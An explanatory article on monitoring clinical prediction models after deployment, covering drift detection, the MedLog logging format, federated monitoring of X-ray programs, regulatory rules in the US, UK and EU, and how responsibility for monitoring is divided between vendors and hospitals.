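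One computer scientist had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Doctors and nurses can't easily catch such failures in a prediction model because they see its alerts one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, makes this point about the original Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently.

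*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, none of which described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing a model after launch. The article doesn't name the review, so the review's methods are hard to check. The article's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" also goes too far, because a study can leave out oversight that the hospital did have.

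Nong and her team found that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). The team suggests that other hospitals may skip it because of the cost, a lack of technical staff or a belief that nobody requires it. Hospitals also have little research to guide them. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and heterogeneous.

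### What working programmes do

One clinical laboratory has a clear rule for deciding when unusual data count as drift. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes a network that helps staff find the few leukaemia cells left after treatment. For each blood or bone marrow sample, software calculates how far the data differ from expected values. A single unusual sample sets off an alert, which staff investigate, but the laboratory treats the problem as drift only if at least five samples from the same day deviate in the same direction.

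In the first six months, 26 of 874 samples set off alerts, and the laboratory's criterion for drift was never met. Most alerts came from individual unusual cases.

The rule almost never gives a false alarm, but it is slow to detect moderate changes. The laboratory analysed about seven samples per working day, and at least five must deviate on the same day to trigger the rule. If a change pushed half of all samples out of range, the chance of this on a given day would be 23%, so detection would take about four working days on average. If the change affected only a fifth of samples, the daily chance would be 0.5%, and detection would take most of a year. A second rule that counts alerts over a month would detect these smaller changes sooner.

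Other programmes concentrate on who takes part in the review. At UC Davis Health in California, a team of experts in population health, equity and information technology met regularly for two years to develop a process for finding and correcting bias, with some input from patients. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how they applied it to a model that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. Staff offer help to patients above a risk percentile that the health system chose based on how many patients its outreach staff could handle. If the model underestimates risk in one group, those patients lose their places to others, so checking overall accuracy isn't enough.

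Clalit reviews every AI product before introducing it, using a checklist of up to 77 items that includes plans for monitoring in later years, according to Jewish News' *WHO names Israeli healthcare AI model among the world’s leading approaches*. This account comes from Clalit's chief innovation officer, but the LDH case is evidence that at least some of the monitoring works.

A hospital also needs a list of everything that depends on a model's scores. The US veterans' health service uses its Care Assessment Needs score to identify high-risk patients when it measures the quality of palliative care. Kolla and colleagues found that this quality measure shifted as the score drifted, so managers could mistake drift in the score for a change in care.

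### A common log for medical AI

Many of the monitoring methods in the previous sections need records that hospitals often don't keep, such as which version of a model produced a score, who saw it and what they did next. Noori and colleagues propose a standard format called MedLog, which creates one record each time a model runs. It has nine fields:

- a header with the time and an identifier
- the model and its version
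- the person or program that ran it
- the patient or other subject of the prediction
- the inputs
- internal details, such as how much each predictor contributed
- the output
- the outcome, added later if it becomes known
- feedback from users

The MedLog format was tested in four places, and three of the tests involved prediction models. At the University Hospital of Bern, MedLog recorded the predictions of BEACON, which warns intensive care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. BEACON updates its predictions every five minutes and produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in under four months.

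Doctors in Bern had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In the records, 16.5% of all alarms did come in the first hour, and these early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending alarms during that hour, when a doctor is usually at the bedside.

The records also revealed a problem that staff had not noticed. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to associate recent tests with higher risk, because doctors test the patients they are worried about. Some of the difference may be justified, since patients who have not been tested for a day are usually less ill. But when a score falls only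 because the data are old, staff could easily think the patient is improving.

BEACON's developers had tested for this effect before launch and found only a small one. But their test excluded periods with missing lactate or blood pressure measurements, which is when old results cause the most trouble.

The alarms may also change the data that the model receives. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The researchers caution that the patient's deterioration could have caused both the alarm and the test. BEACON is part of a randomised trial that compares outcomes with and without its alerts. The trial should give better evidence of its effect on care.

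One of the alarms about the model itself was probably false. The team used a CUSUM chart to monitor the difference in AUROC between men and women in successive 18-day periods, and the chart briefly crossed its warning limit in early February 2026. The difference then shrank, and the team attributed the spike to small numbers of patients. The warning limit was also unreliable, because the team had estimated the normal variation from only two periods. Over the whole study, the AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men, but only 64 of the patients were women.

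In New York, the Mount Sinai health system used MedLog with an Epic model that predicts whether patients will miss appointments, and collected 2.9 million records in eight months. During severe weather, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and the model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084 from an already low 0.646. Retraining on those days would make little sense, since the weather soon returns to normal. A clinic would do better to ignore the scores during a storm or add the forecast as a predictor.

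The test in Vietnam involved only 15 patients with tetanus. A model monitoring their pulse kept raising alerts while they were recovering. Most patients in its training data were recorded only during their first five days in hospital, so the data included few examples of recovery.

MedLog makes such problems easier to find, but Noori and colleagues estimate that a hospital would store gigabytes to terabytes of data a day, and the records contain sensitive information about patients and staff. A log also isn't proof that an alert caused what happened next. If a hospital logs only the cases it already considers risky, it may miss slow failures in routine ones. If managers judge developers by the number of logged errors, developers have a reason to log less.

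A hospital can adopt the format on its own. Comparing hospitals is harder, because the companies that supply records and models would have to use compatible systems. One of the paper's many co-authors works for Epic, which may help, but Noori and colleagues acknowledge that no standard for recording each use of AI in medicine has been widely adopted.

### Monitoring without moving patient data

A *federated* system analyses each hospital's data on site and shares only summary results. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested one at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Britain. They had two commercial programs read chest X-rays from before September 2024, so the study simulated monitoring and didn't affect patients.

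FAMOS checks whether new images look unusual, whether each program reports a finding more or less often than expected, and how often human readers accept its output. None of these checks requires a confirmed diagnosis.

The study reports that a small proportion of images were outliers, mostly because of poor image quality. However, the method set its outlier threshold just above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so it would flag a little under a tenth of them even if nothing was wrong. The check can help staff find bad images, but the number of outliers is a poor measure of drift.

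The programs' outputs stayed stable for most findings. Every finding had control charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a few signals would be expected by chance. The charts also adjusted only for age and sex, so an increase in sicker patients could look like a change in the software.

Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays apiece, in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the programs was stable at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues suggest that the readers whose agreement rose were becoming too trusting (*automation bias*), but they could also have learned when the program was right. Adding X-rays that the program is known to get wrong would distinguish the two explanations, because only readers who trust it too much would accept more of those errors over time.

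The study lost half of its monitoring data because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late. They could therefore report results for images and outputs from only one trust. The 30-day limit would also cause trouble in routine use, since investigating a slow decline requires data from before it began. The first and last authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform, so an independent test would be useful.

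### What regulators require

Regulators have traditionally focused on approving devices before sale. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI to its real-world use during 2026, but warns that this will help only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. The search could have missed trials registered outside the United States or under another product name, but probably too few to change the finding that most devices had no such trial.

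In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This could discourage it from updating a model that has drifted. The manufacturer can instead seek permission in advance by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*, in which it describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

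Such a plan suits predictable updates, such as recalibrating a model each year with a fixed test before release. It is less useful when a new disease changes what the predictors mean, because the plan may not include the right repair. Someone still has to notice when the model needs an update. The rules also don't cover every model, since US law exempts some decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

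The FDA has asked for advice on how to measure devices' performance in real use. In November 2026, the head of ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety, said the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a method. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but its head gave no timetable, budget or names of participants.

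ECRI expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to include errors involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports are most useful for failures that someone can see, such as an alert that suddenly fires for everyone. A doctor is unlikely to report that predicted risks have become 30% too high, because the error can't be seen in any single patient.

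**United Kingdom.** The expert group convened by the UK regulator says a developer must provide evidence that its device performs as intended throughout its life. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend judging each drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients, rather than treating every drift as a breach of that duty. In the mammography example, they say the AI system's decision threshold needed recalibrating after the equipment's software update. They count a change of threshold as a change to the model with a large effect on safety, even if the equation stays the same.

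**European Union.** The EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. Manufacturers will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and hospitals will have to monitor its operation and report risks. These duties have been delayed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start date as August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems.

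### Who should pay, and who should answer for failures?

Responsibility is often unclear because several groups share it. In the 2024 American survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive models said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating them, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors all check the same models. This works only if each group has a defined task, because otherwise each can assume that another is doing the work. Owens and colleagues found that often nobody was responsible for maintenance tasks.

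One argument for making vendors pay for monitoring is that they can pool cases from many hospitals. A small hospital that expects 20 cases of sepsis a year would need five years to collect 100, and even then chance alone could move the ratio of observed to expected cases by 20% in either direction. A vendor with 100 such customers would have 2,000 cases a year, which would cut the margin to about 4%. The vendor can also repair the model once for everyone. In 2024, 80% of American hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplied their electronic records, so monitoring by those companies would reach most hospitals.

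Hospitals would probably still pay through higher prices, but all customers would share the cost. This matters because the hospitals with the least money currently do the least checking. One expert interviewed by Owens and colleagues worried about models that work at a large academic centre and then fail unnoticed at a small clinic in Idaho.

Pooled results can hide a local failure. Suppose that five of 100 hospitals have twice as many cases as the model predicts and the rest have exactly as many. The overall ratio of actual to predicted cases is 1.05, which looks like a minor error. But each of the five hospitals has 100% more cases than predicted, far beyond the 44% that chance would explain in a year. A vendor therefore has to analyse each hospital separately as well as all of them together.

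Vendors also have a commercial reason to report good results. Epic reported a much higher AUROC for its first sepsis model than the University of Michigan found for the same model, partly because the two defined sepsis differently. If vendors do the monitoring, hospitals or an independent body need access to the data and definitions so they can repeat the analysis.

The argument for making hospitals responsible for monitoring a model is that they know about local changes that can make it less accurate, such as a new test kit, a scanner update or a policy of testing everyone on admission. The vendor may never hear about these changes. The hospital also has the data on patient outcomes, often chooses the alert threshold and decides what staff do when an alert arrives. In 2024, half of the American hospitals with predictive models used some that they had built themselves, and those models had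 no vendor to monitor them.

In late 2026, the American Medical Association published a brief that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association represents doctors, who have an interest in sharing the liability, but it is unreasonable to blame a doctor for a calibration error that only data from thousands of patients can reveal. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability from professional accountability, governance within the hospital and oversight by regulators. The distinction is useful because a court can decide who pays for an injury even if it was nobody's job to prevent it.

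A sensible division of responsibilities would have the vendor pay for routine measurement and repair, while the hospital supplies outcome data, reports local changes and decides whether to keep using the model. The contract should specify how quickly the vendor must respond and what data the hospital can inspect. A hospital that builds its own model has to do both jobs, and should include the cost of monitoring when deciding whether to build one.

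The hospital also needs to decide in advance who can switch a model off. ECRI's head urged buyers to settle this before introducing a device. Health Data Management separates three decisions that need an owner: overriding the device for one patient, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back into use. Whoever is at the bedside has to be able to make the first decision. The other two need someone who can see the monitoring results and is on call when the problem appears.

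A clear division of work may still fail if hospitals are better off not monitoring their models. Owens and colleagues argue that institutions can escape liability for harms they say they never knew about, so a hospital that monitors may create evidence against itself. Requiring every hospital to monitor its models would remove much of the advantage of not knowing, particularly if failing to monitor counted as negligence. Small hospitals could comply only if vendors or public funds covered most of the cost.
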